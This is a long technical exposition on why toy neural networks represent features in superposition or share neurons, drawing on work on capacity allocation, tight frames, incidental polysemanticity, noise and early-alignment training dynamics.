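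Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions at different levels of sparsity. The average number of dimensions per represented feature stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities, because most features had formed opposite pairs. Individual features clustered at a few other fractions, including 3/4 for a tetrahedron (four features in three dimensions), 2/3 for a triangle and 2/5 for a pentagon. Larger structures often split into smaller groups at right angles to each other, so that features in different groups did not interfere. For instance, five features in three dimensions could form a triangle and an opposite pair. Each feature in the triangle then has 2/3 of a dimension and each feature in the pair has 1/2, instead of all five having 3/5.

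### Capacity as a budget

Scherlis and colleagues explain why some features get a full dimension while others share one or get none. They treat the total capacity, which cannot exceed m, as a budget to divide among the features. They assume that more capacity for a feature never raises the loss, and that each permitted division of the budget can be achieved by some weight matrix. The marginal value of a feature's capacity is the rate at which a small increase in that capacity would lower the loss. Under these assumptions, the same threshold τ for marginal value applies to every feature at the lowest loss. A feature shares a dimension if its marginal value equals τ at some capacity between 0 and 1. It gets a full dimension if its marginal value is still above τ at capacity 1, and none if its marginal value is already below τ at capacity 0.

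Features share a neuron only when capacity has diminishing returns. If each additional unit of capacity is worth more than the last, fully representing one feature is better than half representing two.

Scherlis and colleagues solve the problem exactly for a network that squares its hidden values and has to compute Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i. The features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Their kurtosis κ, the average of x_i⁴, is large when they are usually zero and occasionally far from it. The expected loss is

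(κ − 1) Σ_i (|W_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i·W_j)².

As in the autoencoder, one term rewards representing features and the other penalizes overlap, though here negative overlap costs as much as positive. Sparse data raise κ and make overlap relatively cheap. If κ exceeds 3, the optimal capacity is

C_i = ((κ − 1)/(κ − 3)) · v_i/τ − 2/(κ − 3),

with values below 0 replaced by 0 and values above 1 by 1. If κ is 3 or less, features never share. For a feature that is zero except with probability p, when it takes one of two opposite values at random, κ = 1/p. Sharing then becomes possible when the feature is active less than a third of the time.

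With two neurons, κ = 11 and four features of importance 2, 1, 1 and 0.1, the capacities add up to 2 when τ = 5/3, and the formula gives 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 0. The first feature gets a dimension to itself, the next two share one, and the last gets none. With six features and three neurons, a feature at least 2.5 times as important as each of the others gets a full dimension at any κ, even when the features are extremely sparse. Trained networks showed a similar pattern with several activation functions.

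This argument identifies the lowest loss but doesn't establish whether gradient descent reaches it. It also assumes that capacity can be divided in any way, which is closer to true for some networks than others. In the squaring network, all features that share belong to one large group, so capacity can shift between them in small amounts. In the ReLU autoencoder, the groups are small and each occupies a whole number of dimensions, which limits how capacity can be divided.

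### Saturated capacity and tight frames

The small groups have a common mathematical structure, which Ivanov and colleagues study through the frame operator F = WWᵀ. Renumbering the features doesn't change this m × m matrix. The dimensionality of feature i is |W_i|⁴ / (W_iᵀFW_i), where W_i is the feature's encoding vector. They prove that if the dimensionalities add up to m, so that capacity is saturated, each encoding vector lies in a single eigenspace of F and the features form tight frames.

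A short calculation shows why. If W has rank m, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|W_i|⁴ ≤ (W_iᵀFW_i)(W_iᵀF⁻¹W_i),

so D_i is at most W_iᵀF⁻¹W_i. Summed over all features, this upper bound is the trace of F⁻¹F, which is m. The dimensionalities can therefore add up to m only if the inequality is an equality for every feature, and that happens exactly when every nonzero W_i is an eigenvector of F.

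Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are at right angles, so the features sort into groups that do not interfere with each other. Within a group, the vectors form a tight frame, meaning they cover their subspace evenly. For any unit vector in the subspace, the squares of its dot products with the group's vectors add up to the same number ρ, the group's eigenvalue. Each feature in the group therefore has dimensionality |W_i|²/ρ.

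Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with five features for "rock", "paper", "scissors", "heads" and "tails" in three dimensions. The first three form a triangle in a plane, with ρ = 3/2, and the last two form an opposite pair perpendicular to it, with ρ = 2. If the vectors have length 1, each feature in the triangle has dimensionality 2/3 and each feature in the pair has 1/2, so the five dimensionalities add up to 3. The paper also uses the symmetries of such groups to classify the polygons and other shapes found in earlier experiments.

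Several arrangements can satisfy saturation. The square, the pentagon and the hexagon all do, because each uses exactly two dimensions, although their losses differ. A saturated arrangement is also not necessarily stable under gradient flow. In the worked case with one neuron and λ = 0.1, the equal mixture (0.694, 0.694) uses the whole dimension but is a saddle. The penalty also makes the shared pair W = [1 −1; 0 0] stable, even though it uses only one of the two available dimensions. Features that share a neuron by accident, while other neurons are unused, can therefore form stable states that the theorem does not cover.

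### When the hidden layer has a ReLU

The results so far don't determine which neurons carry which features. When the 4-gon is aligned with the axes, each neuron carries two features. Rotating it by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to all four but leaves the loss and the dimensionalities unchanged. A ReLU on the hidden layer removes this freedom to rotate.

A hidden ReLU also rules out the simplest kind of sharing, in which two features use one neuron with weights of opposite sign. That arrangement requires the neuron to take negative values. With a ReLU, the feature with the negative weight leaves the neuron at zero, so the output cannot recover that feature. Features that share neurons must therefore activate different combinations of them.

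Elhage and colleagues trained such networks with ten features and five neurons, making each feature three quarters as important as the one before. The table below shows how the lowest-loss solutions changed with sparsity. The last column gives the total number of features on dedicated and shared neurons.

| How often each feature is active | Neurons with one feature | Shared neurons | Features represented |
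|---|---|---|---|
| about 50% or more | 5 | none | 5 |
| about 20% to 50% | 3 | 3 features on 2 neurons | 6 |
| 15% | 2 | 5 features on 3 neurons | 7 |
| 12% | 1 | 6 features on 4 neurons | 7 |
| 5% to 8% | 0 | 8 features on 5 neurons | 8 |
| 4% or less | 0 | 10 features on 5 neurons | 10 |

The most important features keep their own neurons longest, in line with the capacity argument. In the second row, three features share two neurons, and their weights have the sign patterns (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). After the ReLU, the first feature activates only the first neuron, the second only the second neuron, and the third both. If these are the exact weights and only one feature is present, with value 1, the third output receives 2 from its own feature or 1 from either of the others. A bias of −1 turns these into 1 and 0, and the other two outputs are correct without a bias. If the third feature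 has a lower value x, the code is less accurate, because the third output is 2x − 1 instead of x.

At 12%, one of the four shared neurons separates more important features from less important ones. Each more important feature also uses two of the remaining three neurons, and each less important feature uses one, which gives three codes of each kind. Between 5% and 8%, the solution extends this scheme to five neurons. At 4% or less, every feature has its own pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. Elhage and colleagues found no simple description of the code at 15%.

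The table shows only the best of 1,000 runs at each sparsity, so it ranks arrangements by loss and does not show how often training finds them. A run can fall short if a feature starts with negative weights on all five neurons, because the feature then cannot activate any of them. In the sparse limit with zero biases, its encoding vector has no gradient, so the feature stays unrepresented. If the starting weights have random signs, each feature has a 1/32 chance of starting this way, and with ten features, about 27% of random starts contain at least one such feature.

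## Why two features can win the same neuron when neurons are to spare

The two-feature case showed that an accidentally shared neuron is stable once it exists, but not how often training produces one when every feature could have its own neuron. *Incidental polysemanticity* argues that random starting weights make each feature slightly stronger on one neuron than on the others, and that training with an L1 penalty enlarges that strongest weight and eliminates the rest. Each feature therefore ends up on a single neuron. If two features have the same strongest neuron and their weights there have opposite signs, they don't interfere with each other, and both stay on that neuron.

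The argument concerns the autoencoder from the first section, with an output ReLU, an L1 penalty and no biases. It has at least as many neurons as features, and each training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. The starting weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 1/√m, so every encoding vector has a length near 1 whatever the width of the layer. The penalty must be weak enough not to drive all the weights to zero at the start.

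For a single weight, the gradient flow is

dW_ik/dt = 4(1 − |W_i|²) W_ik − 4 Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i·W_j) W_jk − λ sign(W_ik).

The three terms are again feature benefit, interference and the penalty. Feature benefit changes all the weights of feature i by the same percentage, so on its own it would never alter their proportions.

### A threshold that rises during training

Leave interference out for now and write w for the size of one weight of feature i. Then

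dw/dt = 4(1 − |W_i|²) w − λ = 4(1 − |W_i|²)(w − θ),  θ = λ / (4(1 − |W_i|²)).

A weight larger than θ grows and a weight smaller than θ shrinks. Once a weight reaches zero it stays there, because feature benefit is proportional to the weight and is therefore also zero.

The order of the weights never changes. As in the worked case, the penalty drops out of the gap between two surviving weights, which grows at the relative rate 4(1 − |W_i|²), the same for every pair. In fact the equation has an exact solution:

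w(t) = G(t) (w(0) − c(t)).

Here G is a growth factor shared by all of the feature's weights, and c is a level that starts at zero and only rises. The weights that survive at time t are those that started above c(t). Without interference, the weight that started largest therefore always wins.

The threshold rises because the vector's length approaches 1. The squared length changes as

d|W_i|²/dt = 8(1 − |W_i|²)|W_i|² − 2λ|W_i|₁,

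and with a weak penalty the two terms on the right soon almost balance. Setting them equal and putting the result into the formula for θ gives

θ = Σ_k W_ik² / Σ_k |W_ik|.

The threshold is an average of the weights' sizes in which larger weights count for more. If a feature has three weights left, of sizes 0.8, 0.5 and 0.33, the threshold is about 0.61, so the first grows and the other two shrink. As small weights disappear, the threshold rises past weights that were once above it. The process stops when one weight is left, because the threshold then equals that weight's size.

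### How long the elimination takes

Suppose m' weights of similar size are left. The vector's length is close to 1, so each has a size of about 1/√m', and |W_i|₁ is about √m'. The balance of the two terms then makes 4(1 − |W_i|²) roughly λ√m'. This is the rate at which the gaps between weights widen, so it also sets the fraction of the survivors that drop out per unit of time:

dm'/dt ≈ −(constant) · λ m'^(3/2).

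In the solution, 1/√m' increases linearly with λt, so once most of the weights are gone, the number remaining falls as 1/(λt)². Elimination slows over time because its rate depends on how many weights remain.

*Incidental polysemanticity* divides the process into three periods. Until about t = 1/(λ√m), the sum of the weights' absolute values stays near its initial order of magnitude, √m. It then falls as 1/(λt), and after about t = 1/λ it stays near 1, with a single weight left. The post reports a proof of this that ignores interference and relies on assumptions about the starting weights.

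A simulation in the post compares the prediction with the flow for one encoding vector, again without interference. It uses m = 10⁵, λ = 10⁻⁵ and starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.9/√m, and it sets the unknown constants in the prediction to 1. The formula gives about 10,000 surviving weights at time 1,000, about 100 at time 10,000 and one at time 100,000. These times leave out the two factors of 4, as the post does, but the product λt is the same in both conventions.

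The threshold rises sharply. At the start it is about 0.00005, while a typical weight is about 0.003, so more than 98% of the weights grow. By the time the vector has nearly reached length 1, the threshold is about 0.004, and 79% of the weights are below it. The constants are not exactly 1. If the surviving sizes follow an exponential distribution, as they roughly do when only the tail of a bell curve is left, the number of survivors is about 2/(λt)², while the sum of their sizes is still close to 1/(λt).

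### What interference does to the race

Other features affect a feature's weights through the interference term. In a wide layer, two random encoding vectors are nearly at right angles, with a positive or negative overlap of about 1/√m. Interference acts only on positive overlaps and removes them quickly. For two vectors of length 1, it shrinks the overlap at a relative rate of 8, halving it in less than a tenth of a unit of time. By comparison, eliminating small weights takes a time of order 1/λ.

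The post argues informally that interference is weak at this stage if m ≥ n, because its component along W_i is of order n/m, while feature benefit is of order 1 until W_i is close to its final length. This comparison ignores constants and direction, which both matter when the layer is barely wide enough. For random unit vectors, the interference on W_i has a component of about n/(2m) along W_i and about √(n/(2m)) perpendicular to it, leaving out a common factor of 4. The perpendicular component is larger whenever m ≥ n, although the post describes the force as pointing mostly back along W_i.

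A sideways push changes the proportions of the weights. By the time the initial overlaps are gone, it has moved each weight by roughly ½√(n/(2m)) times the typical weight, which is 35% with one neuron per feature (m = n) and 9% with sixteen. Among 256 random weights, the largest exceeds the second largest by only about 30% of a typical weight on average. So when m = n, the initially largest weight must often lose its lead before the slow elimination has properly begun. A footnote in the post allows for this and claims only that the initially largest weight is the most likely to win.

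Interference becomes important again when each feature has few weights left. If W_i and W_j both have nonzero weights on just one neuron k, their collision there can be benign or malign. In a benign collision, where the weights have opposite signs, the features don't interfere and their two races continue independently. In a malign collision, where the signs match, interference shrinks W_ik at the relative rate 4W_jk² and W_jk at the relative rate 4W_ik², so the smaller weight shrinks faster.

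With only one neuron, feature benefit exactly compensated for the smaller weight, so the two features tied. With neurons to spare, the features' other weights keep both vectors close to length 1, so feature benefit is nearly the same for both and no longer compensates. The collision also doesn't hurt the losing feature's weights on other neurons, so one of them can overtake the contested weight and become the winner. The same can happen to the feature with the larger contested weight if that weight was only slightly larger than the feature's next-largest weight, and then neither feature ends up on the neuron.

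The post assumes that interference is probably too weak to revive weights that the penalty has already reduced to zero, which looks doubtful. If W_ik = 0.5 and W_jk = 0.4, the overlap is 0.2. Suppose W_j also has a weight of 0.4 on another neuron, where W_i has none. Interference then pushes the missing weight of W_i away from zero with a strength of 4 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the penalty can hold it at zero only if λ is at least that large. But for the starting weights to survive, λ has to be below roughly 1/√m, which is about 0.06 for 256 neurons. Late in training, revived weights will therefore cancel part of the overlap, and the penalty has to remove them again. The smaller contested weight may still lose in the end, but checking this needs a calculation with all three terms. The post lists their interaction among the gaps in its theory and suggests studying the limit of a very small λ,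 in which interference would remove every positive overlap before the penalty had much effect.

### Counting the shared neurons

The number of collisions follows from symmetry. Nothing distinguishes one neuron from another at the start, so a feature is equally likely to end up on any of the m neurons. Two features have the same winner with probability 1/m, and their weights on it have opposite signs with probability 1/2. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of benign collisions is

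n(n − 1)/2 × 1/m × 1/2 ≈ n²/(4m).

The estimate holds even if the initially largest weight does not win, as long as the eventual winners of different features are spread evenly and nearly independently over the neurons. The early reshuffling by interference therefore has little effect on it.

The formula counts pairs of features, though, and a neuron with three or more contenders appears in it several times. It also says nothing about where the losers of malign collisions go. With as many neurons as features, neither complication is rare, and it may seem surprising that the formula still works there. A different count explains it. Each neuron has two places, one for a feature with a positive weight and one for a feature with a negative weight. Suppose that the n features, after all the malign collisions have been resolved, fill n of the 2m places at random. The probability that both places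 of a given neuron are full is n(n − 1)/(2m(2m − 1)), and multiplying by m gives

n(n − 1) / (2(2m − 1)),

which is again almost exactly n²/(4m).

For 256 features the prediction is as follows.

| Neurons | Shared neurons | Features on shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 64 | 128 |
| 1,024 | 16 | 32 |
| 4,096 | 4 | 8 |

In the first row, half of all features share a neuron while 64 other neurons carry nothing.

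*Incidental polysemanticity* tested the law by training the autoencoder with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons was proportional to n²/m, with a constant close to 1/4. In a reply under the post, the researchers added that the trained weights were all either zero or close to 1 or −1, so it was clear which neurons were shared. This is good evidence for the count in this network, but weaker evidence for the account of how training produces it, since any process that spreads features evenly over the places would give the same number.

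Doubling the number of neurons only halves the number of shared ones. With n features, the layer needs more than n²/4 neurons to bring the expected number of shared neurons below one. For 256 features, that means more than 16,384 neurons.

The post therefore suggests intervening in training by duplicating a shared neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, so that later layers receive the same signal. A little noise is then added to the incoming weights, and training continues for a few more steps in the hope that each copy will end up with one of the two features. In the autoencoder, where incoming and outgoing weights are the same numbers, the equivalent is to divide them by √2. The vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) become (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71), and the noise determines which copy each feature ends up on. Because the overlap stays negative, the two outcomes are independent,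 so one round should separate about half of the shared pairs. Further rounds could separate the rest.

### Noise in place of the penalty

Lecomte and colleagues name noise in the neurons as another cause of incidental polysemanticity, alongside regularization. The following calculation is independent of their paper and shows how noise could have this effect in the same autoencoder. Remove the penalty and add a random vector ξ to the hidden layer, with an independent component of mean zero and variance σ² for each neuron. When feature i is active, the output for an absent feature j becomes

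ReLU(W_i·W_j + W_j·ξ).

Rotating a Gaussian noise vector doesn't change its distribution, so rotating the weights still leaves the expected loss unchanged. Other kinds of noise do distinguish the neuron axes from other directions. Suppose the noise in each neuron is either +σ or −σ with equal probability, and W_j has length 1. If W_j lies on one neuron, the noise reaching output j is exactly σ in size. If W_j is spread over many neurons, that noise is the sum of many small contributions, so its distribution is close to a bell curve, with the same variance but occasional larger values.

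The difference matters when W_i·W_j is negative, because the ReLU then removes noise that is too small to lift the output above zero. With an overlap of −σ, the ReLU removes all the noise for the concentrated vector but leaves an expected squared error of about 0.075σ² for the spread-out one. Noise of this kind therefore pushes features onto few neurons, as the L1 penalty does. Noise that is usually zero and occasionally very large has the opposite effect for slightly negative overlaps, because spreading a vector out makes the typical disturbance larger, so the ReLU removes more of it. Whether noise encourages features to concentrate on single neurons thus depends on the shape of its distribution as well as its strength.

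Once features concentrate on single neurons, two can land on the same one by chance, but noise also favors sharing. If features i and j each have their own neuron, the output for the absent feature receives noise, and the ReLU lets half of the noise variance through. This adds σ²/2 to the loss for each of the two inputs. If the features share a neuron with weights 1 and −1, their overlap of −1 keeps the absent feature's output at zero as long as the noise is smaller than 1. Sharing therefore lowers the total loss by σ², whereas with the L1 penalty the two arrangements had equal losses. The starting weights would still influence which features form pairs.

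Noise can also produce sparse activity through a ReLU in the hidden layer, without any explicit penalty. *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise* reports that training on noisy data adds three implicit terms to the loss, which lead neurons to fire rarely and specialize in high-variance features of the data. Sparse activity reduces the effect of noise because small disturbances don't change a ReLU neuron's output when its input is well below zero, so a neuron that is off for most inputs passes on little noise. However, two features with weights of opposite sign could not share such a neuron, since a hidden ReLU removes negative values. Applying the n²/(4m) law to this setting would require a new argument.

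### Whether the penalty is needed

A reader raised two objections in the comments under *Incidental polysemanticity*. One was that the L1 penalty seemed unnecessary. The reader argued that opposite-sign pairs don't increase the loss even without the penalty, because the two features never occur together. Training would therefore not separate them, and the reader expected a network without the penalty to be even more polysemantic, with many features on every neuron.

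The researchers agreed that every neuron would then have a nonzero weight for every feature. But without the penalty this network has no privileged basis, so only the angles between encoding vectors matter. It is therefore unclear whether a zero-loss arrangement of them should be called polysemantic, and the reader accepted this.

The reply explains why this experiment needs some privileged basis, but not why an L1 penalty should provide it. In the argument above, the penalty both singles out the neuron axes and eliminates all but one weight. The post says that L1 regularization is uncommon and is not the main source of privileged bases in modern networks. It proposes studying whether activation functions and layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activations, lead to similar races. Competition can also arise without any penalty when the starting weights are small.

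### What happens if the features occur together

The other, more serious objection is that the training data never contain two features at once. The reader proposed switching each feature on independently with some probability, as in the original toy models, and measuring how the amount of incidental polysemanticity changed with that probability. The researchers considered their assumption fairly realistic, but granted that the result was sensitive to it and that they had not measured how sensitive. The post says sharing a neuron would also do no harm if two features never occurred in the same context and the context showed which one was meant.

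A pair that has already settled on one neuron stays there under the penalty, as the worked case found. Joint inputs could still prevent the collision if they act before the race is over. To see when, take two features that each have two weights left, on the same two neurons:

W_i = (cos α, sin α),  W_j = (−cos α, sin α),

with α below 45 degrees. Both features have their larger weight on the first neuron, with opposite signs, so without joint inputs both would end up there. Let inputs containing both features again have weight p relative to inputs with one of them, and assume that p is small. The part of the loss that depends on α is then approximately

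2λ(cos α + sin α) + 2p cos² 2α.

The penalty turns both vectors towards the first neuron, and the joint inputs turn them away from each other. The joint inputs have the stronger effect if

4p sin 2α (cos α + sin α) > λ.

The left side is largest, at about 5.7p, as α approaches 45 degrees, so if p is below about 0.18λ, the pair ends up on one neuron from any starting angle on this route. With λ = 0.1 and p = 0.01, joint inputs don't change the outcome. With p = 0.1, they separate the pair as long as the smaller weight is still more than about 11% of the larger one. The vectors then approach a right angle, and any slight asymmetry lets the penalty turn both until each feature has its own neuron.

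This example is favourable to separation because the two smaller weights have equal signs. If their signs are opposite too, the vectors point in exactly opposite directions, and the joint inputs don't push them either way until something disturbs the symmetry. A full network also has many other features, which can interfere with both vectors. Still, the calculation shows that the disagreement depends on how often features coincide relative to the strength of the penalty. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, λ has to be below roughly 0.016 to preserve the starting weights, so joint inputs with a relative weight of only 0.003 could keep some pairs of features on separate neurons.

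Results from related networks are mixed. In the ten-feature experiment by Elhage and colleagues, sharing appeared only as features became rarer, and the capacity calculation by Scherlis and colleagues shows the same trend. Both agree with the reader's prediction, but they are about networks with too few neurons, where sharing can lower the loss.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* found the reverse. Most of its experiments used inputs with very few active features, and when features became more frequent, the trained models became more polysemantic. Making features extremely rare did not solve polysemanticity either. The models started with negative biases in the hidden layer, which helped them reach monosemantic solutions. With rarer features, learning took longer, and weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters during training, removed most of the negative bias before the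 models had learned much. So frequency affected the result partly through the length of training, which the simple argument about joint inputs leaves out. None of these studies changes only the frequency of joint inputs in the autoencoder behind the n²/(4m) law.

Two features can even share a neuron because they are often present together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues this for sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite another network's activations as combinations of a few active units. In its theory, a high probability that two features are present together leads to polysemantic units, because the autoencoder must keep reconstruction error low while limiting how active its units are. The features need not be correlated, since two independent features also coincide often if each is common.

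The toy autoencoder has a similar trade-off if the L1 penalty also applies to joint inputs, where both features are present. On these inputs, two separate neurons have a total activity of 2 and a penalty of 2λ. If both features instead have the weight 1/√2 on one neuron, with equal signs, that neuron has an activity of √2 and a penalty of only about 1.41λ, and the output is still correct. However, the shared neuron produces an error of ½ whenever one feature appears alone. Its total loss is lower than that of separate neurons if each feature appears without the other in less than about 0.59λ of its occurrences. With λ = 0.1 that is about 6%, so two independent features would each have to be present in more than 94% of inputs. Joint inputs thus tend to separate opposite-sign pairs at moderate frequencies, but at very high frequencies they favour a shared neuron that responds to both features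 with the same sign.

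## How neurons compete for features from small starting weights

The competition in the previous section required an L1 penalty and started with encoding vectors of nearly full length. Training can also divide features among neurons without a penalty if the weights start close to zero. Each neuron's weight vector then turns towards some direction in input space before it grows. This phase, usually called early alignment, determines most of what the neuron will represent while its output is still negligible.

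The autoencoder from the earlier sections hardly shows it. Near zero and without a penalty, its flow is dW_i/dt ≈ 4W_i, which lengthens each encoding vector without turning it. Turning requires separate incoming and outgoing weights, as in the network

f(x) = Σ_k a_k ReLU(w_k·x).

Here w_k is the vector of neuron k's incoming weights, and its i-th entry, W_ik, is the weight of feature i on that neuron. The neuron's outgoing weight, a_k, is a number or a vector depending on the output. The loss is half the mean squared error, so the factor 4 does not appear in these gradients.

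### Turning first, growing later

Suppose the output is a single number. While all weights are tiny, the output is close to zero and the error on each input is simply its target. Gradient flow then gives

dw_k/dt = a_k D,  da_k/dt = D·w_k,

where D is the average of target times input over the training set, counting inputs that leave the neuron inactive as zero.

While D is constant, w_k changes only along D. The part of w_k at right angles to D keeps its starting size, while the part along D eventually grows like e^(|D|t). For example, a neuron might start with |w_k| = |a_k| = 10⁻⁶, a positive outgoing weight and w_k at right angles to D. After 4/|D| units of time, w_k is within about 2 degrees of D, but its length is only about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching a length near 1 takes more than three times as long. A neuron with a negative outgoing weight turns towards −D instead.

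The ReLU complicates this because turning can change which inputs activate the neuron, and so change D. In general, the directions climb a function on the sphere, and *Compressive Sensing* (2026) explains that this function often seems to have few critical points. Many neurons therefore end up sharing the same few directions, only three in the paper's illustration.

### When one neuron takes several features

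*Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss and orthogonal inputs* (Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion, 2022) follows this process from start to finish for training inputs at right angles to each other. If the axes are chosen to line up with the inputs, each input is a single feature with value 1, as in the simplified autoencoder. The network outputs one number, and its target for feature i is y_i.

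In this setting the early flow is easy to read off weight by weight:

dW_ik/dt = a_k y_i / n if W_ik > 0, and 0 otherwise.

Consider a neuron with a positive outgoing weight. Its positive weights on features with positive targets grow, and its positive weights on features with negative targets shrink to zero. Any weight that starts negative stays where it is. The neuron therefore turns towards a sum of all the positive-target features on which it started with a positive weight, each in proportion to its target. If it started positive on every one of them, its final direction is

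D₊ = (1/n) Σ_{y_i>0} y_i x_i.

Neurons with negative outgoing weights do the same for the features with negative targets.

So training merges several inputs into one neuron. With three features and targets 1, 1 and −1, a neuron that reaches D₊ has incoming weights proportional to (1, 1, 0), so it responds equally to features 1 and 2. This doesn't increase the loss here, because both features have the same target.

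Neurons in the merged direction also grow faster. A neuron that reads both positive features grows at the rate √2/3 ≈ 0.47, while one that reads only one of them grows at 1/3. If all neurons start at length 10⁻⁶ and we ignore the time they spend turning, the merged neurons reach a length near 1 after about 29 units of time, when the single-feature neurons are at about 2% of that. The merged neurons then fit both positive targets, and the loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.17. The neurons for the negative target need about 41 units, so the loss stays level in between, near a saddle. Boursier and colleagues prove that this order of events holds in general. However many neurons the network has, it ends close to a network with two, one along D₊ and one for the negative targets.

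The proof assumes that the targets are nonzero and that the sums of their squares differ between positive and negative targets. It also assumes that each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights start with equal length, although Boursier and colleagues consider this a convenience. Finally, at least one neuron with a positive outgoing weight must start with no negative weight on any positive-target feature, and the mirror-image condition must hold for the negative targets. A random neuron meets the condition for positive targets with a chance of 1 in 8 in the example, but about 1 in 2 million with twenty positive targets, so the required width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In narrower networks, Boursier and colleagues expect that the loss will still reach zero, but with more than two directions. By the argument above, the signs of the starting weights would then decide which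 features each neuron merges.

The starting weights must also be exponentially small in the number of inputs. With twenty equal positive targets, a neuron that misses one of them grows at 97% of the full rate. Starting from 10⁻⁶, it still reaches about 70% of the winners' length by the time they fit the data.

The experiment in the main part of the paper used 60 neurons and two inputs, one with each sign. Training left the saddle at zero after about 5,000 steps and the next saddle after about 11,000, as predicted. The experiment shows many neurons learning the same direction, but with only one input per sign, it couldn't test whether a single neuron merges many features. Only the proof supports that claim.

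### Alternating Gradient Flows

The same sequence of slow turning and sudden growth appears in many small networks. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) built an algorithm from this sequence that predicts which features a two-layer network learns, and when. The algorithm divides neurons into dormant ones, with weights near zero, and active ones, which shape the output. It starts with all neurons dormant and repeats two steps.

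In the first step, the active neurons stand still and leave a residual r(x), the difference between the target and the current output. Every dormant neuron turns, independently of the others, in the direction that increases its utility

U = average over x of f_k(x)·r(x),

where f_k is the neuron's own contribution to the output. Utility measures how well the neuron's output matches the remaining error. It also sets the speed of growth. If θ contains all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, and these enter its utility as a product of two factors, as they do for a ReLU neuron, then

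d|θ|/dt = 2ηU|θ|,

with U evaluated at unit length. A neuron's jump time is the moment when its length reaches 1. The neuron with the earliest jump time becomes active.

In the second step, the algorithm minimizes the loss over all the active neurons together, leaving out the dormant ones. An active neuron can shrink during this step until it is dormant again. The algorithm then recomputes the residual, which changes the utility of every remaining dormant neuron, and returns to the first step. It stops at a local minimum or when no dormant neurons are left.

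### Two features of unequal strength

Take two features that never occur together and appear equally often, each with value 1. The network has two outputs. Feature 1 has the target (2, 0) and feature 2 has the target (0, 1), so feature 1 is twice as strong. Writing w₁ and w₂ for a neuron's incoming weights and a₁ and a₂ for its outgoing ones, the initial utility is

U = a₁ ReLU(w₁) + ½ a₂ ReLU(w₂).

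A unit-length neuron has a maximum utility of ½, which it reaches when it reads only feature 1 and writes only to output 1. A unit-length neuron devoted to feature 2 has a utility of ¼.

Suppose neuron A starts with positive weights everywhere, and neuron B starts with a negative incoming weight on feature 1 and positive weights for feature 2. A turns towards feature 1. B never responds to feature 1, so it can only turn towards feature 2. Let both start at length 0.001 with η = 1, and ignore the time they take to turn. The algorithm then gives the following sequence.

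| Time | What happens | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | both neurons are dormant | 1.25 |
| 6.9 | A becomes active and fits feature 1 | 0.25 |
| 13.8 | B becomes active and fits feature 2 | 0 |

When A jumps, B's length is only about 0.03. B keeps that progress, and its utility does not change because feature 2 is still missing from the output.

How cleanly A specializes depends on the difference in strength. Its weights for feature 2 also grow, at half the rate. If A started with equal weights on both features, its weight on feature 2 is about 3% of the other when it becomes active. With strengths of 2 and 1.9 the figure would be about 71%. Once A has fitted feature 1, small weights ε and δ between A and feature 2's input and output change the loss by

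¼[s₁(ε² + δ²) − 2s₂εδ],

where s₁ and s₂ are the two strengths. This is positive when s₁ > s₂, so A sheds the weaker feature during the plateau, at a rate of at least (s₁ − s₂)/2. If the strengths are nearly equal, shedding is slow and B becomes active almost at the same time, so there is hardly a plateau. A can then keep some incoming weight on feature 2, because B's outgoing weights can cancel the false output.

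Kunin and colleagues prove that their algorithm matches gradient flow, in the limit of vanishing starting weights, only for diagonal linear networks. Each neuron in those networks reads one fixed input coordinate, so training determines only the order in which features are learned, not which neuron learns each one. For other networks, including the one in this example, there is no general proof, but the algorithm agrees with earlier theory and with simulations. They also point out that loss curves in practice often show no visible steps.

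### Why some features merge and others separate

The features in this example went to different neurons, but in the setting of Boursier and colleagues features with targets of the same sign merged. The difference lies in the targets. Take two equally frequent features whose targets are vectors y₁ and y₂ of length 1, at an angle ψ to each other, and a neuron with non-negative incoming weights such that w₁² + w₂² = 1. Its best outgoing direction is along w₁y₁ + w₂y₂, and with that choice its utility is proportional to

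|w₁y₁ + w₂y₂| = √(1 + 2w₁w₂ cos ψ).

The maximum is at w₁ = w₂ if ψ is less than 90 degrees, so the neuron takes both features equally, and at a single feature if ψ is more than 90 degrees. Two targets of 1 correspond to ψ = 0, and targets of 1 and −1 to ψ = 180 degrees. An autoencoder has a separate output for each feature, so ψ is exactly 90 degrees, and neither outcome is favored when the features are equally strong. This calculation covers only the first neurons to grow. If they merge two features with similar but unequal targets, later neurons have to supply the difference.

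Theorems about clustered data differ on whether a neuron combines clusters or specializes in one. *Feature Averaging* (2024) shows that in classification with several clusters per class, gradient descent drives each neuron's incoming weights towards a weighted sum of all the cluster centres in its class. The network classifies new data almost perfectly, but the paper attributes its lack of robustness to this averaging. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) proves that ReLU neurons with small random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights each specialize in a single cluster. That theorem covers only the early part of training, in the limit as the starting weights approach zero. The results don't contradict each other, because the set-ups differ. Whether clusters share a target is a likely reason for the different outcomes, though neither theorem varies the targets alone.

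Speed can favour sharing in more complicated tasks too. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) analyses a ReLU network on a task where the correct response depends on context. The network divides up the work in the way it can learn fastest, with neurons that respond to mixtures of conditions and serve several contexts. These neurons resemble the merged neurons along D₊, which grow faster because they collect a useful signal from more inputs, and in both cases the sharing is not caused by a shortage of neurons.

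### From saddle to saddle

The loss stays level, drops and then levels off again in both the two-feature example and the case of orthogonal inputs. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) gives a general explanation for this pattern.

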